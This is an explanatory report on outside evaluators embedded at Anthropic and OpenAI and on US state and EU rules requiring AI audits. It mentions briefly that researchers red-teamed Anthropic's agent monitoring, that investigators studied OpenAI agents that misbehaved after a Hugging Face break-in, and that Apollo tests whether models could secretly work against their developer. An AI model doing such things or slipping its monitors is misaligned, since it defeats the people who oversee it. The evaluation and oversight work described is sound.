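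Working on site can also better protect the developer's secrets from hackers. Remote access may involve sending login credentials over the internet to an organisation with weak security. On site, evaluators can use the developer's own computers in a locked room, much as the European Central Bank's inspectors do when they examine a bank.

### The first assessments at Anthropic and OpenAI

In March, one METR employee spent three weeks red teaming part of the system that monitors Anthropic's internal agents. Two months later, METR published the Frontier Risk Report, its risk assessment of four leading companies. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, METR had worked inside only one of those companies by then.

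After the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI let three outsiders investigate how its agents had behaved. Two were METR employees and one was a researcher from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how people could lose control of AI systems. OpenAI first gave them two days on site and then invited them back twice, for a total of six days. They couldn't query the model involved or look directly at data from OpenAI's infrastructure.

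The three investigators studying misbehaving AI agents also had far more material than they could read, so they delegated much of the analysis to other agents. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, wrote that these agents' output was often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand", as Mother Jones reports. With more days on site, the investigators could have checked more of that work themselves.

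At about the same time, METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to examine OpenAI's monitoring system. Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes the terms. From 21 July to 11 August, the two researchers could read internal code and documentation and talk to some technical staff. OpenAI escorted them on site, and the devices it issued them never left the premises. They gave OpenAI a 61-page report but agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact the summary, and the evaluators had no right to disclose those redactions independently.

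The reviews of monitoring at Anthropic and OpenAI each found weaknesses that the company had not known about. OpenAI says it has since fixed those that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood have not verified the fixes. Their findings were also out of date by the time the summary appeared on 22 October, because it described the system as it was three months earlier, before OpenAI finished expanding it.

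These three assessments were very small, totaling about 13 person-weeks on site even if everyone worked full time.

METR's later study of how fast Anthropic is developing its models is a better example of what the public can learn from inside access. Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that METR interviewed employees and analysed internal data that Anthropic provided from mid-August to late October. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were getting better at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and believed that much of the speedup came from AI itself.

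METR also compared the public version of Anthropic's August risk report with a private version and other unpublished data, and concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". Nobody could have discovered this from the public report alone. The finding was awkward for Anthropic because its chief executive had just asked the industry to slow down, but it may have appealed to investors, since the company was about to sell shares to the public.

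Anthropic's redactions prevented METR from publishing more detailed estimates. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a post reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show competitors how to go faster. The second reason is serious, because faster progress elsewhere would add to the risk that METR was studying. But that reason could justify hiding almost any useful fact about training, and the company that profits from the secrecy decides when to apply it.

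### From two pledges to seven agreements

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that the company was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators, an arrangement he promised would be ongoing, so that outsiders could verify whether developers follow their stated safety practices. The same day, Altman pledged employee-like access at OpenAI. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's head, welcomed the idea but warned against letting a few organisations control the oversight.

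Six days later, Anthropic named the consultancy Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, with its AI business Faculty leading the work. Negotiations with the nonprofits took longer. According to Reuters, Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what outsiders could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks said that Anthropic later became more open. On 15 October it announced that METR and SecureBio were also working with it, and described three levels of access:

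- Evaluators at the lowest level, such as SecureBio, carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish.
- At the middle level they receive more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic can redact their reports, but they can challenge the redactions publicly.
- METR is at the highest level, which combines employee-like access with similar publication rights.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November, with four organisations.

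| Evaluator | Developer | What it examines | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Risks, incidents and the company's practices | Its findings, subject to narrow redactions |
| SecureBio | Anthropic | The chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August risk report | A review, if Anthropic approves |
| Faculty (Accenture) | Anthropic | Models' abilities, weaknesses and alignment | Less than METR |
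| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Whether models could secretly work against their developer | Two reports |
| METR | OpenAI | Bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest training run of its kind, then its monitoring | Findings, after OpenAI's redactions |
| Transluce | OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | One report, on released models only |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | The internal workings of models during training | Lessons from the work as it progresses |

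METR's work at OpenAI is narrower than its work at Anthropic. It concerns OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model tries tasks and receives rewards for good results. Within that run, METR can choose its own priorities and look for failures that OpenAI's tests missed. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this is less than METR had proposed. OpenAI has only preliminarily agreed to the second assessment, which covers monitoring.

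Goodfire's role is closer to consulting. It will help OpenAI debug training runs, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying that the "primary audience" is its own researchers. Mowshowitz compares this to contract work and cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly refused. Its work may make OpenAI's models safer, but it is not an independent evaluation of them.

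### Three agreements compared

METR's agreement with Anthropic and the Apollo and Transluce agreements with OpenAI show how much the terms differ.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | Ongoing, under Amodei's pledge | Four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Systems | Roughly what Anthropic's risk assessment teams can use | Selected models, checkpoints, training data and monitoring records | A handful of models, selected tests, old transcripts and safety documents |
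| Staff contact | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | Approved staff, with OpenAI involved before substantive talks with others | Approved researchers |
| Payment | METR uses its own funding | OpenAI supplies tools and computing power | No fee, but OpenAI covers computing costs |
| Redaction | Narrow categories, which METR can publicly dispute | Confidential information, but not because a finding is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
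| Unreleased models | Architecture normally off limits | Access to selected ones | Access to at least one, but no published results |
| If they disagree | METR can say publicly that a redaction goes too far | Apollo can say what it could not assess and why | OpenAI's executives, then a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board |

Apollo's team of six is the largest of the OpenAI evaluators whose team sizes are public, and it can examine models at several points in training. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the right to explain the limits of its work as essential to the agreement. That right is an improvement on the terms in the summer, when METR and Redwood couldn't independently disclose OpenAI's redactions.

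The rule about conversations is more restrictive. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that OpenAI ignored a warning from its monitoring system. Apollo can't publish this unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it from other evidence. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. The rule prevents Apollo from publishing a remark it misunderstood, but it also gives OpenAI a lot of influence over findings that rest mainly on what staff say.

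Transluce cannot publish its results about internal-only models, which are the models for which inside access matters most. The committee will receive the complete, unredacted findings, so at least some people with authority over OpenAI will know about any problems Transluce finds. Transluce will also publish what access it requested and what OpenAI declined.

### How the terms measure up to the Forum's conditions

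METR's agreement with Anthropic comes closest of these to the conditions in the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter. Six METR employees have office space, company hardware and broad access, and Anthropic cannot veto their findings. The main gap is information about model architecture, a model's basic design. Anthropic worries about leaks because evaluators may also work for other companies. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic will generally try to share these details after internal approval if there is a strong enough reason.

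The gap could matter for safety because some new architectures may make a model's reasoning harder for people to follow, a danger that former OpenAI employees have warned about. An evaluator who can't see the design may not know that monitoring the model's reasoning is about to become less useful.

The Forum also wanted several evaluators at each company, so that the evaluators could disagree in public. Anthropic and OpenAI have each chosen more than one, but given them mostly different jobs. For example, if Transluce decides that OpenAI's alignment tests are good, only METR is likely to challenge that verdict, through its search for failures those tests missed.

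Protection from retaliation is harder to judge from the published terms. Transluce takes no fee that OpenAI could withhold. But the two organisations have not settled the details of a larger assessment planned for early 2027, so OpenAI could respond to a harsh report by offering less access.

Accenture has the clearest problem with independence. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Accenture and Anthropic have run a joint business group under a partnership they announced in December 2025. That group is surely the kind of commercial tie the Forum's letter rules out. Anthropic is also paying Accenture directly for its evaluation work, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in the effort over five years.

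AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that Anthropic chose direct funding because the work was urgent, and that the company wants pooled or government money in the long term. Accenture can also supply far more staff than a nonprofit. But Accenture still has a reason to stay on good terms with a business partner, so its findings will need more outside checking than METR's. Anthropic's list of requirements for evaluators, as Clubic describes it, includes financial independence from Anthropic.

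### The argument over "employee-like access"

OpenAI's critics say it has not kept Altman's promise. In WXPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, complains that the assessments are very narrow and that only two of the four organisations seem free to talk to employees. None of the four can read OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work. An evaluator who reads only formal documents may never learn that engineers were worried about a test the documents describe as a success.

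Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, replied that evaluators are getting "deep access" to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models. OpenAI also told NPR that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with evaluators over time. It added that evaluators can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list.

The critics are right about the promise, as Transluce's description of its access confirms. The lack of standards is a weak excuse. Anthropic had no standards either, yet within five weeks of Amodei's pledge it gave METR nearly the same access as its own risk teams. METR had also published detailed proposals by the time OpenAI announced its agreements.

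A short pilot is still a reasonable way to find practical problems before giving outsiders more access. Mowshowitz agrees with the critics about Altman's pledge but welcomes the agreements, since nobody forced OpenAI to make them. He is more worried that OpenAI's announcement cited its commitments under the White House accord and did not mention the pledge, which might mean the company has quietly adopted a lower goal. The terms of the 2027 assessment with Transluce should show whether he is right.

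### Three dismissals at OpenAI

The dispute about staff contact is especially tense because OpenAI dismissed Korbak, Balesni and a third safety employee, Jasmine Wang, in October. OpenAI said they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Korbak and Balesni believed the reason was contact with outside evaluators. According to CNBC, OpenAI disputed this and said it was still committed to embedding outside assessors.

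The three gave their side in a letter to OpenAI's safety bodies. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, describe three quite different cases:

- Korbak was METR's technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation. He says he tried to follow OpenAI's policies, which it was still developing at the time.
- Balesni was working with people at other companies to keep models' reasoning open to monitoring. He says he kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details before sharing documents.
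- Wang had access to an executive's email for recruiting. She says the IT department failed to remove it when she asked, and that she reported it within minutes when she opened a sensitive message by accident.

They also deny leaking information to the press. Outsiders have only their account and OpenAI's brief statements, and the two are at least partly compatible. If the policies were unclear, Korbak could have acted in good faith while OpenAI sincerely believed that he had shared too much. Wang's case, as she tells it, has nothing to do with evaluators.

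Korbak and colleagues feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to end its work with METR or to give outside evaluators much less access. The work with METR did not end, since METR is among the four organisations OpenAI chose in November. On access, Korbak said on X that Altman's promise had turned out to be "an awkward overpromise".

The letter also asked OpenAI to state clearly how employees may work with outsiders. The November agreements do part of this by listing approved staff. But if anyone else approaches Apollo, the evaluators must involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation, so an employee who fears being fired can't quietly report a problem this way. In October, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, which would be better. OpenAI could still have a say over which trade secrets appear in the report without knowing who said what.

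### The choices in designing an embedded assessment

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, written mainly by researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), sets out seven questions that a developer and an evaluator should settle before they start.

| Question | Main options | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| What should evaluators examine? | Agent monitoring, agents' permissions and security controls, model alignment | At least all three |
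| How should they gather information? | Systems, staff and documents | The same access as employees who do similar work, with reasons for any refusal |
| How long should they stay? | A fixed period, a flexible one, or continuously | Continuously |
| When should they come? | When the developer chooses, at regular intervals, after an incident, or unannounced | A continuous presence, with extra investigations after serious incidents |
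| What terms should apply? | Rules on access, security, independence and legal protection | Agree on all of them in advance |
| What should they publish? | Anything from nothing to a detailed report | A detailed report at least every quarter |
| Where should they take serious concerns? | A senior employee, the board or another oversight body, a government | The senior employee, then the board, and eventually government if others fail to act |

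The paper also proposes that the developer publish a response listing the recommendations it will adopt, and report on its progress. This would address a weakness of the summer's review at OpenAI, where the public had to take the company's word that it had fixed the faults.

The recommendation to stay continuously is the most ambitious one. The argument for it is that models and safeguards change too quickly for occasional visits. Suppose that evaluators come for $v$ weeks in every period of $T$ weeks, and that a fault appears at a random time and lasts $d$ weeks. The chance that they are on site while the fault exists is

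$$\frac{v+d}{T},$$

or 100% if $v+d$ is larger than $T$. With a six-week visit every half year, a fault that lasts four weeks overlaps with a visit only 38% of the time ($10/26$). For a fault that lasts three months, the figure is 73% ($19/26$). A permanent team would be there for both, though it might not notice them.

That is an advantage, particularly for short-lived faults, but it is smaller than it appears from the figures because evaluators can often study an old fault from the developer's records. The Hugging Face investigators worked this way, but they were limited by their dependence on the data OpenAI supplied. A permanent team would already know the systems and have the legal agreements in place when an accident happened.

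### Cost, secrecy and the risk of capture

In the example above, a permanent team needs more than four times as much staff time as the two visits. If METR's six people at Anthropic work there full time for a year, they will use about as much staff time as a hundred visits like the one in March. The paper accepts that evaluators may have to give up some pre-release tests and research to do this work.

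During the March visit, one person found previously unknown weaknesses in three weeks. While qualified evaluators are so scarce, a short first visit to another company may reveal more than another month at Anthropic. The paper accepts regular visits, with follow-up after incidents, as an interim arrangement. That is probably the best use of the available evaluators for most developers now, but permanent teams should work where agents have the most freedom to act.

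Longer stays also expose evaluators to more secrets, some of which they will overhear by accident. Developers can restrict what evaluators see, record their activity, keep them away from unrelated projects and temporarily bar them from joining a competitor. The paper argues that with strong enough limits, evaluators could pose less risk than employees, who may be free to move directly to a rival.

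These protections have drawbacks. One advantage of working inside a lab is overhearing unexpected problems, and an evaluator in a separate room will hear less. At Anthropic, even METR researchers who collaborate with the company on other projects can't see the embedded team's work, according to Clubic. This keeps secrets within a small group, but the team can't easily ask those colleagues to check its reasoning.

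Developers also worry that an embedded evaluator's notes could end up in a lawsuit. A court once ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach. The paper suggests several ways to reassure developers, including agreed procedures for handling such demands. One suggestion, a clause that lets a developer withdraw before the evaluator publishes, would do more harm than good, because a company could use it to suppress the reports that the public most needs. If developers insist on such a clause, the evaluator should at least be free to announce that the developer withdrew.

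The last danger is capture, in which evaluators grow familiar with a developer. Rotation is meant to limit this. Someone who eats lunch with Anthropic's engineers every day may find it harder to write that the engineers' work is unsafe. Anthropic compares its evaluators to the bank examiners that regulators place inside large banks, but admits that the comparison is imperfect. A bank examiner works for a regulator that the bank can't dismiss, whereas METR is at Anthropic by invitation.

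One useful safeguard in US banking law bars certain senior examiners from taking paid work from a bank for one year after supervising it. The paper cites this rule when discussing how to protect trade secrets, but a ban on joining the examined bank does more to prevent capture. OpenAI's protocols already include cooling-off periods. To protect both the public and OpenAI's secrets, they would have to cover jobs at OpenAI as well as at its competitors.

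## Laws and pledges that call for outside evaluation

METR works inside Anthropic at Anthropic's invitation, which Anthropic could withdraw. Lawmakers in Europe and several American states have begun to write outside evaluation into law, but their rules create four different duties that are easy to confuse.

A duty to disclose only requires a developer to report whether outsiders took part in its tests, so the developer can comply by reporting that none did. A duty to allow testing requires outsiders to test the model itself. Under a duty to commission a compliance audit, outsiders check whether the developer followed the law and its own safety rules, but they might never prompt the model. A duty to use a licensed evaluator limits whom the developer can hire.

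| Duty | Where it appears | Who must comply, and from when |
|---|---|---|
| Disclose the use of outsiders | Illinois SB 315, sections 10(a)(5) and 10(c)(2)(C) | Large developers, in stages from 1 January 2027 |
| Allow outsiders to test the model | EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, safety chapter, Appendix 3.5 | Companies that have signed the 2025 code |
| Commission a compliance audit | Illinois SB 315, section 10(d) | Large developers, from 1 January 2028 |
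| Use a licensed evaluator | California AB 1405 (registration only) | Anyone selling or conducting audits of compliance with state law, from 1 January 2029 |
| Use a licensed evaluator | California SB 813 and Connecticut HB 5222 | Nobody, since both schemes are voluntary |
| Use a licensed evaluator | Federal FRONTIER AI Act | Nobody yet, since it is only a bill |

### Outside testing under the EU's code

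Of these instruments, only the European code requires developers to have outsiders test their models. Developers can sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Appendix 3.5, quoted in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, requires signatories to "ensure that adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations". They are exempt if the new model is at least as safe as a suitable earlier one, or if they have searched for qualified evaluators and found none. The second exemption could matter a lot in fields such as virology, where few organisations can run such evaluations.

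The code is still firmer than developers' own safety policies. Anthropic's policy provides for outside evaluation "as appropriate" and OpenAI's "when available and feasible", which leaves the decision to each company.

### The annual audit in Illinois

Illinois's SB 315 requires yearly AI audits. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) records votes of 110–0 in the House and 52–5 in the Senate. Laws in California and New York generally rely on developers to assess and report their own risks, according to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026). Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) finds no equivalent of the audit in either state. Anthropic and OpenAI both backed the Illinois law. TechNet,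 a coalition of technology executives, objected to the audit, according to PYMNTS's *Illinois Governor Signs AI Safety Regulation Requiring Yearly LLM Audits*.

The audit in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies to companies that train a model with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations and had revenue above \$500 million in the previous year. It covers only catastrophic risk, which means a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over \$1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve a weapon of mass destruction, certain crimes that a model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model that escapes its developer's or user's control.

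The developer chooses the auditor and may pay it, but the payment can't depend on the result, and neither party may have a financial interest in the other. If Anthropic still owns shares in Goodfire, this rule would stop Goodfire from auditing Anthropic but not from auditing OpenAI, because it doesn't cover investments by a developer's competitors. It is less clear whether Accenture could audit Anthropic, because the two run a joint business group and the Act doesn't define "financial interest".

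This is close to the system that failed in Gujarat, where each plant picked and paid its own auditor. Illinois has added a ban on rewards for a good result, but it doesn't require random assignment of auditors or repeat checks.

### A model released in March 2028

Suppose that a company with revenue of \$2 billion in 2027 releases a new frontier model on 1 March 2028. Under SB 315 it has to do the following:

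- Keep a disclosure statement on file with the Illinois Emergency Management Agency, naming its major owners, and pay a share of the cost of running the law. This duty starts in 2027.
- From 1 January 2028, publish and follow a safety framework covering ten subjects. They include how the company uses third parties to assess risks and how it manages dangers from its own internal use of models.
- By the day of release, publish a transparency report, which can be part of the system card. The report must summarise the company's risk assessments, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved.
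- Hire an auditor every year, starting in 2028, and provide all the materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the company has published. The company can make the auditor read them on its premises and forbid copies.
- Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the agency and the attorney general.
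- Send the agency summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months.

The Act doesn't require the company to finish the audit before releasing the model, so the company could launch it in March and receive its first audit report in December. The auditor would then check whether the company had assessed the model as it promised in its framework, but wouldn't have to test the model or decide whether the framework was strict enough. If the company had promised outside evaluation "as appropriate", the auditor would struggle to find a violation even if no outsider had evaluated the model.

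The fines for breaking the law would also be small for this company. The maximum is \$1 million for a first violation and \$3 million for each later one, and \$3 million is about 13 hours of its revenue. A published report of failure could cost it more than that in lost customers.

California's SB 813 would leave outside evaluation of the same model voluntary. The final text, on the legislative tracking site GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) page, creates a status called independent verification organisation (IVO) for evaluators with proven expertise, but under Section 8898.4 no developer has to hire one. The company might not be able to find an IVO in March 2028, because the state's Government Operations Agency has until 1 January of that year to write the application requirements and selection criteria.

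The main legal benefit of volunteering is modest. If someone sues the company over harm from its model, the company can point to an auditor having followed a standard identified under SB 813. This counts as relevant evidence but doesn't settle the case.

### Registered auditors and approved evaluators

California's governor approved SB 813 and its companion, AB 1405, on 9 September 2026. SB 813 takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the office of its author, Sen. Jerry McNerney. An independent verification organization (IVO) may charge market rates, but the agency must consider whether the IVO is free from the control of the companies it assesses.

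AB 1405 sets compulsory rules for auditors, not developers. From 1 January 2029, only registered auditors may sell or conduct a "covered AI audit", which examines the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law. That definition probably excludes most of the work in earlier sections, such as Apollo's tests for deception or METR's measurements of time horizons. Registration is also weak evidence of quality, because the state doesn't examine auditors' competence first, the way it will for an IVO. Auditors register by describing their services and methods and paying a fee, and the state can remove those who break the rules.

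The law's rules on conflicts of interest are more specific than those in Illinois. The text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) bars people from discussing a job with a company while they are auditing it. It also keeps them off an audit if they held a responsible job in the area under audit at the company within the past 12 months. If METR's assessment of Anthropic had been a covered audit, the METR employee could not have kept working on it while discussing a job at Anthropic. An earlier version of the bill would also have barred auditors from joining the company for 12 months after the audit. The final version dropped this, so auditors can discuss a job with the company as soon as the audit ends.

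Connecticut passed HB 5222 in May 2026. Kalkar and colleagues describe the law's pilot, in which the state can approve up to five IVOs to assess AI systems against the state's standards. Companies join voluntarily, and those whose systems pass can use the result as supporting evidence in civil cases. The pilot covers more kinds of AI system than the Illinois audit, so it could include a tool that screens job applicants. Virginia has ordered a study of whether IVOs would be useful, and an Ohio bill would create a voluntary licence.

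### The federal bill and the White House accord

Members of both parties introduced the FRONTIER AI Act in Congress in July 2026. It would combine the Illinois mandate with licensing for the assessors. The largest developers would have to be assessed every six months by an IVO licensed through the Department of Commerce, to verify that they were limiting catastrophic risks. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal government's AI testing body, would develop evaluation methods and standards. In October 2026, Kalkar and colleagues still listed the bill as introduced but not passed.

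A federal discussion draft from June, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would license evaluators to carry out similar assessments every six months. It would also override some state AI laws and protect evaluators from lawsuits, except those over wilful misconduct. Some protection makes sense, since a developer could otherwise threaten a small nonprofit evaluator with ruinous legal costs. But protection this broad would also cover an evaluator that missed a serious danger through carelessness.

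If a federal law requires equivalent audits and incident reports, Illinois can let developers follow that law instead of the state's own.

The White House accord of September 2026 asks its six signatories to work with an outside "auditor or evaluator". A company can therefore choose an auditor to review its paperwork instead of an evaluator to test its models. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force, so the government can't fine a company for breaking it.

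SB 315 could give such promises some legal force. From 2028, a large developer must follow its own published framework, and Illinois can penalise it if it doesn't. If OpenAI or Anthropic wrote its promise of embedded evaluators into its framework, breaking that promise would violate the law. The rule also gives cautious lawyers a reason to keep promises out of the framework or make them vague.

### The case for mandates and the objections

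The best argument for mandates is that outsiders would no longer depend on a developer's goodwill. Under SB 315 the auditor has a legal right to the records it needs, and every large developer must provide them, so a company that cooperates doesn't fall behind one that refuses. This may be one reason Anthropic and OpenAI supported the law.

However, only the compliance auditor has that right. It would not have given SecureBio its fifth day with GPT-6 Astra, because SB 315 doesn't regulate tests before release. The law also protects safety staff who report to officials and managers, but it doesn't mention reports to auditors. A separate change to Illinois's whistleblower law may help, since it protects employees who disclose a violation in good faith and doesn't limit whom they can tell.

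Critics object that the methods are too immature. SB 315 tells auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", but *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* (Malackowski and Malackowski, 2026) argues that the profession the law describes does not exist. This objection is weaker against a compliance audit than against a test of the model, because an auditor can learn from records whether a company ran the tests it promised and whether a senior manager reviewed the results. It is much harder to verify that a company has controlled its catastrophic risks, as the FRONTIER AI Act would require, and even METR could not settle on one time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol.

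California has chosen to develop standards before requiring audits. MLex (2026) quotes Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, who expects more rules to follow and predicts that 2027 will be "the year of the AI audit". Her prediction may be too early, since California's own deadlines fall in 2028 and 2029. Waiting also gives auditors fewer chances to learn by doing audits, because few companies will pay for one that nobody requires.

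The shortage of evaluators is a more serious problem for a federal mandate. Suppose the FRONTIER AI Act covered five companies, and each assessment took six people two months. Two assessments a year at each company would occupy ten people full time, equal to two-fifths of METR's listed technical staff. That is possible, but it would displace other work. SB 315 lets an auditor hire or contract with people who understand frontier models, so accounting firms could do much of the Illinois work, but they would be recruiting from the same small group.

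The strongest objection is that a certificate can reassure people without giving them much information. A company that passes its Illinois audit has "substantially complied" with a law that lets it write most of its own safety rules, but customers may think independent auditors found its models safe. Kalkar and colleagues want each finding to apply only to a particular version of a system in a particular use, not to a developer or brand in general. They also quote a warning that an evaluator who sees only what the developer chooses to show is "reviewing assertions with a stamp on them".

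Reports that disclose an audit's limits would reduce this risk. AB 1405 requires auditors to describe what they could not examine and any important gaps in their access, but they only have to give the report to the company. Illinois's SB 315 requires publication, but its list of contents doesn't include such a statement. Illinois could add one so that readers of a favourable audit also learn what the auditor could not examine.
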